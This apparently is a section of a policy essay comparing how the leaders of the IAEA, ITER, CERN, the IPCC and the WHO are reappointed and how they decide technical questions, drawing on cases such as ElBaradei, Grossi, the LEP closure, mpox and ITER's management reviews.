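Whether a state can block a renewal depends mostly on the voting rule. In November 1996, 14 of the UN Security Council's 15 members voted to give Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term, but the United States vetoed it and he left office. Any of ITER's seven members could also veto an extension for its Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, whose first five-year term ends in October 2027. At the IAEA, if every Board member votes, a government needs eleven others to vote with it to block a renewal.

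A leader can be renominated without their home government's support. By 2021 Ethiopia had turned against Tedros over the war in Tigray, and it later asked the WHO to investigate him. Germany and other states, rather than Ethiopia, nominated him for his second term.

### Washington and the third term, 2005

ElBaradei's second term was to end in late 2005, and he was willing to serve a third, but the Bush administration wanted him out. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, he had told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were not authentic, and American officials thought him too lenient towards Iran. In public, they cited a principle of the Geneva Group, which consists of the UN's large Western funders, that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two terms.

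Dafna Linzer reported in The Washington Post in December 2004 that American officials had been going through intercepts of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for grounds to remove him. American officials also sounded out possible rivals, including Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister. None had come forward by the deadline at the end of the year. Informal consultations went on for months. According to the IAEA, the Board's chair, Ingrid Hall, was to report on them at meetings starting on 28 February, and the Board meant to decide by June.

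In early June ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, in Washington. News reports said the Americans wanted a tougher line on Iran. The United States dropped its objection to his reappointment, and within days the Board gave him a third term. Scoop's *IAEA Board Re-Appoints Elbaradei to Third Term As Director-General* noted that the appointment would go to the General Conference in September. In October ElBaradei and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

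ElBaradei's reappointment shows that one strong state could not dictate a renewal under a two-thirds rule, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the wish for renewal affected what he did. He contradicted the United States, the agency's largest funder, on the question it cared about most, two and a half years before the vote on his renewal, and he kept his job. But the reappointment argument assumes that a powerful member can deny renewal, and Washington could not block him alone and had no candidate to replace him. Most of the Board's members also did not want the agency to endorse the case for invading Iraq, so a Director General who courted the whole Board, and not just its most powerful member, would have behaved in much the same way.

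The two-term principle did not last. In 2017 the IAEA Board of Governors, on which the United States always sits, gave Yukiya Amano a third term by acclamation. Its chair, Seokolo, announced in *Statement by Chairman of IAEA Board of Governors* that the term would run until November 2021. The United States got on well with Amano. A government can invoke a limit that is only a principle against a leader it dislikes and ignore it for one it likes, which is a good reason to make the limit a written rule.

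### What judges and central bankers add

Five bodies produce too few reappointments to measure anything, but international courts produce thousands of votes. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack (2017), in *The Judicial Trilemma*, compared four courts and interviewed judges. They argue that states designing a court want three things and can have at most two of them in full:

- independence, meaning that judges decide without fear of what governments will do to them;
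- accountability, which states usually seek through terms that they can renew or decline to renew;
- transparency, meaning that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

Governments that can see a judge's votes and also control the judge's reappointment can punish a vote, which weakens the judge's independence. The International Court of Justice runs this risk because its judges serve renewable nine-year terms and sign their opinions. Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union also serve renewable terms, but the court issues a single judgment without published dissents. The European Court of Human Rights publishes dissents, but since 2010 its judges have served non-renewable nine-year terms.

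Keeping votes secret does not always protect members who seek another term. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and cited rulings in cases he had helped to decide. The Appellate Body did not attribute opinions to individual members, but it was publicly known who had heard each case.

Probably the best evidence anywhere for the argument against reappointment comes from the European Court of Human Rights. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten studied dissents from the period when the court's judges could still be re-elected. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party to the case, but no sign of wider geopolitical bias. Øyvind Stiansen later compared judges' behaviour before and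 after the 2010 reform, which ended reappointment, and found that they became less inclined to side with their own governments.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992), the usual reference on central banks, found that more legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries. In developing countries, legal independence predicted little, but frequent replacement of governors went with higher inflation. This result concerns job security, not whether a second term is available. The causation can also run the other way, since governments sack governors when inflation gets out of control.

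I would apply the judges' result to international bodies only where the conditions match. A Strasbourg judge seeking another term needed renomination by one particular government, so that government alone could block it. ITER's unanimity rule comes close to this. The IAEA's Board does not, because a Director General can lose the support of several important states and still have enough votes. Executive heads also sign decisions individually, so their positions cannot be concealed within a group as an EU judge's can. A body with an executive head can therefore choose between only two corners of the trilemma. It can keep the power to refuse a second term, or give it up and lose the main way of holding the leader to account short of dismissal.

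### Why the IPCC moved to one term

The IPCC came to a single term differently, through an outside review. Its 2007 assessment had made the embarrassing error of stating that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents the world's science academies, to review how the Panel worked. A committee led by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, reported that August.

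At the time, a Chair could serve two terms, or about twelve years. The committee thought that too long for a field that changes quickly and provokes much dispute. It recommended limiting the Chair and the working groups' co-chairs to a single assessment, so that each assessment would start with new leaders and a variety of views. It worried more about scientists growing stale or defensive in office than about governments buying their loyalty.

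Governments adopted the limit in 2011. Rajendra Pachauri, the Indian engineer who had been Chair since 2002, stayed on to finish the fifth assessment.

The change also removed one means of political pressure. Under the present rule, Robert Watson, the Chair whom governments replaced in 2002, would have left at the same time, but no government could have used his departure as a warning to others.

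### What a single term costs

The obvious drawback of term limits is the loss of experience. The IPCC loses less because its limit applies to each post rather than to a person's whole career there. All four candidates for Chair in 2023 had already helped to lead an assessment, and Skea had co-chaired the working group on cutting emissions.

Rotating leaders between posts is harder in an organisation with one top job and a long project. Bernard Bigot took over ITER in March 2015, when it was in serious trouble. A single five-year term would have ended four months before assembly of the reactor began in July 2020, so ITER's members extended his tenure. The benefit of that decision is less clear now than it seemed then, because his successor, Barabaschi, had to deal with faulty components soon after arriving. A new leader also finds it easier to say that a schedule is unrealistic.

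Another drawback is that the leader is weak near the end, when governments wait for the successor and staff start looking after their own futures. A leader limited to a single term never has a re-election ahead. The evidence for this weakness is thin, and Tedros is a partial counterexample. He has made the deepest cuts in the WHO's history during his second and last term, though the loss of American money gave him little choice.

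Then there is the next job. A ban on reappointment removes one future employer and leaves all the others.

### Grossi and the next job

Grossi's case shows how strong that pull can look even without a term limit. *Statement by the Chair of the Board of Governors* (Šrámek, 2023) announced his second IAEA term, which runs until 2 December 2027, and he could seek a third. He is instead seeking the UN post, over which five governments hold a veto. His inspectors' work directly involves two of them. Russian forces hold the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026.

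General Assembly resolution 79/327, adopted on 5 September 2025, asks candidates who hold posts in the UN system to "consider suspending their work" during the campaign, according to the UN's *Process 2025-2026*. The Security Council agreed to repeat the request in the letter that opened nominations. Rafael Grossi kept his post at the IAEA while running for secretary-general. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reports his written explanation that the texts obliged him only to consider suspending his work, that he had done so, and that the nature of his responsibilities meant he had to carry on. Rebeca Grynspan, who ran the UN's trade and development agency, stepped aside, as PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026) reported.

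A former UN official described the danger to PassBlue with a hypothetical case in which something happens at Zaporizhzhia, Grossi wants to take a hard line, and Moscow tells him to back off. Unlike an acting head, Grossi would have to weigh a Russian veto over his own future. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, of the Center for International Law Research and Policy, expected Grossi to avoid angering Washington, and pointed to his closed-door meetings with the US Secretary of State. Sam Daws, a former UN official, was more favorable, calling Grossi "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant". He noted that the IAEA's loose ties to the UN system leave some doubt about whether the request covered Grossi, though he thinks it probably did.

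Iran makes the harshest accusation. In December 2025 its UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, told the Security Council that Grossi was unfit for the post because he had deliberately failed to condemn the attacks on Iranian sites under IAEA safeguards (Vilches Arguello, *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy*, 2025). In 2026 Esmail Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, accused him of undermining the agency's neutrality and said that other states were using its reports to build cases against their enemies (Dunya News, *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate*, 2026). Days later the spokesman for Iran's atomic agency said that it did not trust Grossi and accused him of pursuing political calculations (Haberler, *İran Atom Enerjisi Kurumu, UAEA Başkanı Grossi'yi "siyasi" davranmakla suçladı*, 2026).

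Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı, İran'ın kendisine yönelttiği eleştirileri "siyasi bir tepki" olarak nitelendirdi* (2026) reports that Grossi called Iran's criticism of him a "political reaction". He gave a fuller answer at a press conference in October 2025, recorded in UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025). He said that if he pleased one country he would displease another, and that the selection process has vetoes. He also rejected the idea that an IAEA report had led to the June war, saying it contained nothing fundamentally different from what the agency had been reporting for years.

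A candidate who needs to avoid vetoes from Washington, Moscow and Beijing gains little by openly taking sides. But he can gain by keeping quiet, and Iran, which has neither a veto nor a seat on the Council, is complaining about what he did not say. However, not blaming anyone publicly is also how he works. In *Von Wien nach New York?*, a newspaper portrait by Steiner (2026), he explains that if he points a finger at someone, there may be no second conversation. His inspectors need that conversation whether or not he wants another job.

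Some of his statements can't have helped him in Washington. Arab News' *Iran 'is not and was not' developing nuclear weapons* takes its title from his assessment, made when he was already known to be interested in the UN post. He also called for restraint within days of the American and Israeli attack in February 2026.

Comparing his conduct before and after he became a candidate would help, but it is unclear when his candidacy began. Argentina nominated him in November 2025. He had talked about running that April, two months before the June war, and Jiménez thinks he began planning early in 2024. So there is no firm evidence that the campaign changed a finding, and no reliable way to rule it out. Judging by the straw polls, the campaign has not brought him much either.

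In its January 1946 resolution on the terms of the first Secretary-General, the General Assembly asked governments not to offer a retiring Secretary-General, at least immediately, any government post in which confidential knowledge might embarrass other members. The request did not cover jobs at other international organisations, and the IAEA Statute has no equivalent for the agency's head.

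## What leaders can decide on scientific and technical questions

Voting rules and term limits matter most where the leader holds technical authority, meaning the power to settle a scientific or technical question, or to act on the answer, without asking member states first. The five bodies give their leaders very different amounts of it, in three kinds:

- Directing research is deciding which machines and experiments get money, staff and time.
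- Finding facts is establishing what is true, for instance whether a country holds uranium that it has not declared.
- Declaring an emergency is announcing that events are serious enough to need an international response.

Declaring an international health emergency takes judgment as well as facts, because two epidemiologists can agree on every case count and still disagree about whether it is time to alarm 190 governments.

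| Power | What the leader may do alone | Who advises | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing research (CERN) | Run the laboratory within the approved programme | Experiment committees, the Research Board and the Scientific Policy Committee | The Council |
| Finding facts (IAEA) | Direct inspections and decide what to report, and how | The safeguards department | The Board decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance |
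| Finding facts (IPCC) | Preside, and suggest wording | The authors | The authors on substance, and governments on the summary's text |
| Declaring an emergency (WHO) | Declare an emergency and end it | An Emergency Committee | Nobody, though governments can ignore the advice that follows |

ITER's Director-General also directs technical work, but the members make many of the parts themselves, so the harder problem is controlling the design.

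### Directing research at CERN

CERN's Convention gives the Council the major decisions, and changing a programme's definition requires the approval of two thirds of all member states. The Director-General attends Council meetings without a vote.

Under CERN's (2023) terms of reference, the appointed members of the Scientific Policy Committee serve as individuals for a single four-year term and cannot also sit on a national delegation. The Director-General must give them whatever information they need, and they can meet without the Director-General. The Council does not have to follow their advice.

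The Director-General can act on their own authority within the approved programme, and managers are the first to decide what falls within it. In 1976 the physicist Carlo Rubbia was pressing CERN to convert its newest accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron, into a proton-antiproton collider, while Germany and Britain wanted to cut the budget. According to *Carlo Rubbia and CERN*, a 2024 set of slides by former Director-General Llewellyn Smith, management therefore classed the collider as an experiment on an existing machine, which did not need the Council's approval. Rubbia's team and a rival one used it to find the W and Z particles in 1983, and a Nobel Prize followed the next year.

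Management spent months openly making the case for the project to the Council and to the Scientific Policy Committee, whose members had advised approval, according to *The LHC Timeline* (2017), an oral history with another former Director-General, Luciano Maiani. Still, the scale of the project's success makes the manoeuvre look better than it might have. If the beams had failed, governments trying to save money would have had good reason to ask why they had not been given a vote.

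### Two Directors-General, 1976 to 1980

Two people made that decision, because CERN then had two Directors-General. Since 1971 it had run as two neighbouring laboratories, one for existing research and one to build the new accelerator, each with its own head. The Council merged the laboratories in 1976 but kept two heads. According to CERN's *Léon Charles Van Hove*, John Adams, an engineer, was Executive Director-General, in charge of administration and the construction of machines and buildings, and Léon Van Hove, a theoretical physicist, was responsible for research.

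Wilson (2011), in *Sir John Adams*, recalls that while the Council was deciding, Adams could not see why it thought it needed two heads. The delegates trusted him with accelerators but wanted an eminent physicist to manage the research. Wilson, who had worked under Adams and was lecturing in his memory, says the two men made the arrangement work.

The collider's history partly supports this. Van Hove was enthusiastic, while Adams raised many questions but did not oppose it. Llewellyn Smith's *Herwig Schopper as Director General of CERN 1981-1988* shows that Adams at first resisted the next big machine, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP). He relented because a proton machine, which became the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), could later go into the same tunnel. So a project that a physicist favored had to get past an engineer of equal rank before it reached the Council. This is a useful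 check if the two get along, but if they had not, only the Council could have settled their quarrels.

In 1981 the Council returned to a single head, Herwig Schopper. He soon overrode strong technical advice from Adams, Rubbia and others, who wanted a LEP tunnel of about 22 kilometres to avoid the difficult rock under the Jura mountains. The Council had approved the project as a whole, but Schopper chose the length, 27 kilometres. Water broke into the tunnel in 1986, as his critics had feared, and stopped work on that stretch for eight months. But the longer tunnel, which CERN still uses, later allowed the LHC to reach higher energies.

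### Closing LEP

By 2000 LEP had run for eleven years and was due to close in September so that builders could install the LHC in its tunnel. That summer its detectors began to record a few collisions that looked as if they had produced the Higgs boson, the last missing particle in the standard theory, with a mass of about 115 GeV (a unit of particle mass). Maiani, then Director-General, extended the run by a few weeks.

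On 3 November the experimenters presented their results. Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000) reported combined evidence of 2.8 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from ordinary background, and background alone would produce an excess this large about twice in a thousand tries. Physicists ask for five sigma before they announce a discovery.

LEP's supporters wanted to run it for another year. Their best argument, recorded in the minutes of the committee that oversaw the experiments (CERN 2000), was that if there was a real signal at 115 GeV, running in 2001 would give a discovery at 5.3 ± 0.5 sigma. Physics World reported that the figure dropped to 4.3 sigma for a signal at 116 GeV, and that the committee rated the chance of reaching five sigma as even.

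Maiani consulted three committees on whether to run LEP for another year, and none could decide. The experiments committee reached no decision, and the Research Board and the Scientific Policy Committee were both split. The New York Times' *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics* reported an unconfirmed account that the Research Board's vote was nine each way with one abstention. Maiani and his directors then decided to close LEP. In CERN's *At work on LEP, the world’s most powerful electron–positron collider*, he recalls writing to the policy committee's chair that he would not risk reaching September 2001 with the evidence still short of a discovery, the LHC late and CERN's finances worse. He put the cost of another year at 120 million Swiss francs, much of it in penalties to building contractors.

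Many physicists were furious, and technical staff learned of the closure from a press release. The staff association accused Maiani of acting "on the sly". Patrick Janot, LEP's physics coordinator, told Swissinfo that 1,400 people had signed a petition, with support from several Nobel laureates. In 2001, Janot still argued in *Higgs Searches at LEP and at the Tevatron* that six more months would have given a clear opportunity for a fundamental discovery.

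LEP's supporters had one appeal left, to a committee of the Council, which met on 17 November. Maiani remembers that the Council accepted his advice, while Physics World reported that the delegates could not agree and so his decision stood. Both accounts fit the statement in CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001), according to which the delegates noted the divided scientific opinion and, "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme", supported the Director-General in continuing it.

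LEP was already scheduled to close in 2000, so Maiani needed nobody's agreement to close it, while his opponents needed a consensus to keep it open. If the plan had been to run LEP through 2001, the same split among the experts would have worked against him. Much of a Director-General's apparent authority over science comes from the fact that the existing plan goes ahead when experts are evenly divided.

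Later results supported Maiani's decision to close LEP. In 2012 the LHC experiments found the Higgs boson at about 125 GeV, beyond LEP's reach, so the events LEP recorded in 2000 were almost certainly background. Maiani could not have known that, and he had based his decision on money and schedule. The schedule argument proved weaker, since the LHC was due to start in 2005 and did not collide protons until late 2009. Even so, within a week he ended a dispute that three expert committees had failed to end, and he took the blame for it.

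### From an inspector's sample to a verdict

At the IAEA the facts concern governments, which have their own interest in what the answer is. Article XII of the IAEA Statute sets out what should happen when inspectors find a breach of safeguards, the agency's checks on nuclear material, and *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* breaks the procedure into steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, through the deputy who heads the safeguards department.
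2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board calls on the state to put matters right.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

In practice, the Director General has much more discretion than this reading suggests. Carnegie Endowment (2011) cited a rule of procedure under which the Director General must urgently tell the Board of any fact that may require it to intervene, and concluded that the Director General largely decides what to report. Shortly before, Iran's ambassador had hinted that Yukiya Amano, then Director General, had an ulterior motive for sending the Board an unusually full account of North Korea's nuclear programme.

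The secretariat has also stopped ruling on non-compliance. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, a study of how the agency reports breaches, traces this to 2003, when the secretariat decided it no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" each time it reported a breach. Inspectors now describe what they found, the Director General decides how to present it, and the Board decides whether it counts as non-compliance. Findlay approves because the secretariat keeps its reputation for neutral technical work and governments take responsibility for the political judgement.

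A Board verdict needs only a majority of the members voting, less than the two thirds required to appoint a Director General. The Board can also treat similar facts differently. Findlay's case studies cover eight countries, but VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance. The other two countries were South Korea and Egypt. South Korean scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium without declaring it, and in 2004 the Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea's defenders could say that the quantities were tiny and that the country had admitted the enrichment. Iran's diplomats have long attributed the outcome to South Korea's alliance with the United States.

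### Iraq, early 2003

The inspectors in Iraq worked under a Security Council mandate, so Mohamed ElBaradei reported directly to the Council. The United States believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Its two most concrete pieces of evidence were the Niger uranium papers and a large order of aluminium tubes that might have been parts for enrichment centrifuges.

The agency's staff could check both the Niger papers and the tubes. They compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the formats and signatures did not match. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. Engineers examined the tubes, the factories and the purchasing records, and found that they fitted Iraq's explanation that it wanted to copy an artillery rocket. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence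 or plausible indication of a revived weapons programme. He did not certify that Iraq had nothing to hide, and he had asked for a few more months to finish.

Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong, and American-led forces invaded that week. Cheney's doubt had some basis, because before the 1991 Gulf War the agency had inspected the sites Iraq declared and missed a large secret programme elsewhere. But in 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

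The Director General of the IAEA can refuse to put the agency's name to a claim. In 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei refused to endorse claims about Iraq's nuclear program made by the United States, the agency's most powerful member, and nobody overruled his finding. But he had no control over what the United States did next, and it could invade Iraq without getting the finding overruled.

### Iran, 2025

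The Iranian case took the ordinary route, through the Board. In November 2024 the Board passed a resolution, proposed by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, that asked Grossi for a comprehensive account of Iran's past and present nuclear activities. Governments can in this way decide what the director general reports on, although they do not write the report.

Grossi delivered the report on 31 May 2025. His inspectors concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites, as part of an organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. They also reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. They had no credible indication that a similar undeclared programme was still running. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, its first such finding against Iran since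 2005.

Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran blames the report. Grossi replied that it contained little new, which is fair for the three old sites, since the agency had been asking Iran about them for years. Israel had also been preparing the operation for months, so the vote is unlikely to have caused the attack, though the attack's defenders could cite it. Most headlines conflated Grossi's finding about the past, his measurement of the present stockpile, and the legal verdict that governments voted for.

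On the day of the first attack, Grossi had already reminded the Board that IAEA members had declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities to be violations of the UN Charter (IAEA, 2025). According to the same November report, the agency had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons. After that, it could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The Director General's authority over facts depends on inspectors being able to visit sites, and a state can end that authority by refusing them entry or making inspections too dangerous.

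### The IPCC Chair and the line-by-line text

An IPCC Chair has no comparable authority over findings. Other experts and governments review drafts of each chapter, and its authors decide on the content. Governments accept the long report as a whole, not sentence by sentence.

Government delegates and authors meet for about a week to approve the IPCC's short summary for policymakers. With the draft on a screen, the working group's co-chairs take it one sentence at a time, and a sentence stands when no government objects. If a delegation proposes a change, the relevant chapter's authors say whether the evidence supports it, and they can refuse wording that contradicts their chapter. Small groups negotiate the hard passages separately, and the last session often runs through the night. For the synthesis report, which draws the whole assessment together, the IPCC Chair leads the writing team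 and presides over the approval session.

Governments tolerate this because they can't easily disown the result afterwards. If a negotiator at a climate summit disputes a sentence in the summary, their own government has already approved it. The authors are present during the approval because governments would otherwise be writing the science.

The authors' check works better against additions than against deletions. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut most of the summary's section on international cooperation, along with charts that sorted countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on cooperation, complained in an open letter that it had become a summary by policymakers, not for them. The deleted material stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. The cuts added nothing false, and scientists had no rule to invoke against an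 omission. Bargaining until nobody objects also favours delegations with the stamina and staff to outlast the others. In Interlaken in 2023, the meeting ran two days over, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before the end.

The Chair has influence, but it is informal. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how strongly to describe the human effect on climate, with Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisting. By several accounts, the Chair, Bert Bolin, ended the dispute by suggesting the word "discernible". He could only suggest it, and the lead authors had to be willing to defend it. The lead authors then edited their chapter to match the agreed text, as the rules allowed, and critics accused one of them, Ben Santer, of doctoring the science. This is a reason to be wary of any procedure that allows the underlying evidence to be edited to match a negotiated summary.

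### Declaring a health emergency

The WHO's power to declare an international health emergency grew out of an action a Director-General took without clear authority. In March 2003 SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, was spreading from southern China through air travel. The international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, but the Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, issued a worldwide alert. On 2 April the WHO advised travellers to postpone unnecessary trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and on 23 April it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto.

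Canada protested strongly, and Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva. The WHO had planned to review its advice against travel to Toronto after three weeks but withdrew it within a week, citing a fall in new cases and Canada's promise to screen travellers. In May, Toronto hospitals discovered a second cluster. The early withdrawal looks like a concession to a rich member, although the case numbers in late April supported it. The rest of Brundtland's performance impressed governments. Also in May, the World Health Assembly endorsed the use of unofficial reports and public alerts, and two years later it adopted the revised International Health Regulations, a treaty that puts these powers into law.

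The treaty's term is a "public health emergency of international concern". It means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Under Article 12 the Director-General decides whether one exists:

- The Director-General consults the country where the outbreak is. If the two disagree for 48 hours, the process goes ahead regardless.
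- The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee, choosing its members from a roster of experts. At least one should be an expert whom the affected country has nominated.
- The committee hears the affected country and gives its view.
- The Director-General weighs that view with the evidence and the risks to health and travel, then decides.

Neither the committee nor the Assembly can reverse the decision by vote, but its consequences are limited. The Director-General's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed, and governments need not follow them. A declaration works mainly by getting the attention of ministers and donors.

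### January 2020 and July 2022

The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when there were about 580 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. Its members split roughly in half over whether the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros did not declare one. He flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January and reconvened the committee on the 30th. By then there were more than 7,800 cases in 19 countries. The members were almost unanimous in favour of declaring an emergency, and he declared one.

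The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by two former heads of government, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020. The treaty allowed Tedros to do so even though the committee was divided, but he waited for it to agree. The week's delay probably did less damage than what followed, since the panel described February 2020 as a month that most governments wasted despite the declaration.

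In July 2022, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although most of his advisory committee opposed it. He had accepted the committee's advice in June not to declare one. When the committee met again on 21 July, it did not reach consensus. Tedros said nine members were against declaring an emergency and six were in favour. He declared one two days after the meeting, with more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries. He described himself as a tie-breaker, although there was no tie. The WHO's account of the meeting lists the arguments on each side but does not include a vote count.

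Members who opposed the declaration pointed out that the outbreak was largely confined to men who have sex with men, that few patients had died, and that declaring an emergency might add to the stigma. Those in favour expected the outbreak to keep growing. Cases peaked within weeks and then fell, and Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023. Vaccination and changes in behaviour explain much of the fall, and nobody has shown how much the declaration contributed to either.

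### The amendments of 2024

After Covid, governments expanded this power of the Director-General when they could have removed it. The Assembly agreed the amendments in June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025.

The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also decides on after hearing the Emergency Committee. It applies to a communicable disease that is already an international emergency and needs faster and fairer joint action across whole governments. The disease must be spreading widely, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also be overwhelming health systems and causing serious social and economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Negotiators discussed an intermediate warning below the full emergency, which might have helped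 in January 2020, but left it out.

### One person or a committee

The case for giving the power to one person is that a single leader can act on a minority view when experts disagree, as Tedros did over mpox, and everybody knows whom to hold responsible. A committee that needs a majority to act treats a split as a no, as the Council's delegates in effect did with LEP. This is a poor default in an epidemic, because the harm from waiting grows by the day and a declaration is fairly easy to withdraw.

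The argument against letting one person decide is that one person is easier to pressure. The WHO's Director-General depends on the affected country for data and access, and may need its vote later. West Africa's Ebola epidemic shows how this can go wrong without the public knowing. Guinea confirmed the outbreak in March 2014, and Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents showing that, two months before the declaration, WHO officials worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The emergency committee could not have raised the alarm itself, because it meets only when the Director-General calls it. When Chan called it, it unanimously advised her to declare an emergency.

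The WHO's present arrangement therefore has a weakness that did not show in the mpox decision. The Director-General can declare an emergency against the experts' advice, but can also keep the question from reaching them. It would remove that bottleneck to let a majority of the committee declare an emergency on its own initiative, while the Director-General kept the power to declare one without it. This would also produce more false alarms, which are expensive. When Chan declared the 2009 swine flu a pandemic, some governments' contracts with vaccine makers took effect automatically, but the disease turned out to be milder than many had feared. The WHO had kept its advisers' names secret, though it now publishes them. Critics found that drug companies had paid some of the experts who shaped its pandemic guidance, but an outside review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had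 swayed the decision.

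## Whether the leader controls the organisation

A leader can have the authority to settle a technical question but lack the means to carry out the decision. Controlling the organisation means being able to choose and replace deputies, move money to where a problem has appeared, and settle design disputes so that the losing side builds what the leader decided. When Herwig Schopper chose the 27-kilometre tunnel at CERN, he had technical authority, and he also controlled the organisation because his own laboratory placed the contracts. An ITER Director-General with equally good reasons for a longer tunnel would have had to persuade the European agency that constructs ITER's buildings, and then find someone to pay for the extra digging.

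### Parts instead of money

According to ITER, its members planned to deliver 90% of the project in kind, as components and buildings. Under the agreement that the European Commission published, each member contributes through a "Domestic Agency", a separate legal body that places contracts with manufacturers. For each package of work, the central organisation and an agency sign a document that fixes the technical specifications. The members value these packages in an artificial currency, the ITER Unit of Account, so that each can add up its 9.1% of the reactor without arguing about prices and exchange rates. If a component costs more to make than the negotiators assumed, the member making it pays the difference.

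Every member wanted its own industry to learn how to build fusion reactors, so the negotiators divided even single components among members. Six agencies supply the superconducting cable for one set of magnets, and two agencies wind it into coils. Under the original plan for the vacuum vessel, the doughnut-shaped chamber at the centre of the machine, European companies would make seven of its nine sectors and South Korea would make two, with different manufacturing techniques and tolerances. Members later moved two of Europe's sectors to South Korea.

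The agreement makes the Director-General responsible for the quality and fitness of all these parts. But the manufacturers have contracts with the agencies, which get their money from their own governments. A Director-General who wanted a part changed therefore had to negotiate with an agency that had no reason to pay for the change. Science (2014) reported that when conflicts arose, agencies sometimes bypassed the management and pressed their case through their countries' delegates on the ITER Council.

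ITER's members also divided the senior posts among themselves. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Deputies Named* (2006) lists six deputies to the first Director-General, Kaname Ikeda. They came from China (administration), Russia (fusion science), the United States (the reactor itself), South Korea (central engineering), India (heating and control systems) and the EU (safety). The EU's candidate had already become principal deputy, as CORDIS reported, and Ikeda was Japanese, so every member had someone in a senior post.

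Some of the deputies were well qualified. Russia's Valery Chuyanov had worked on ITER since 1992, and the American Gary Johnson had led its vacuum vessel group. But Bigot, a later Director-General, wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that the deputies running the technical departments also acted as official representatives of their countries. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement's ban on taking instructions from governments. It also meant that a Director-General who wanted to move a deputy would be taking a post away from a government.

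### The 2013 assessment

ITER's agreement requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to examine how well ITER is managed. The assessor has full access to staff, books and records, and reports only to the Council. For the third assessment, the Council chose a firm led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014), two other Americans helped him: Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy energy secretary. They reported in October 2013. Disputes over the design had stopped work on the reactor's foundations that June, and the work did not restart for eight months.

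The assessors described a project that was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). They called the leadership weak and said it lacked urgency. They also criticised the culture as too academic, and Claessens (2020), in *How to Manage Such a Complex Program*, quotes their view that debates dragged on and that "key decisions lacked ownership". Science reported several further findings:

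- Management was inflexible and top-heavy, partly because the nationalities of senior managers and staff had to match the division of funding.
- Political considerations often swayed votes in the Council.
- The Council acted only on unanimous decisions, with devastating effects on cost and schedule.

The last finding is odd, because the agreement requires unanimity on the total budget, the main management structure and the choice of Director-General, but not on most other matters. On those, the members must try for consensus, and if they fail they can hold a vote weighted by contribution. The Council had apparently got into the habit of giving every member a veto that the agreement did not provide.

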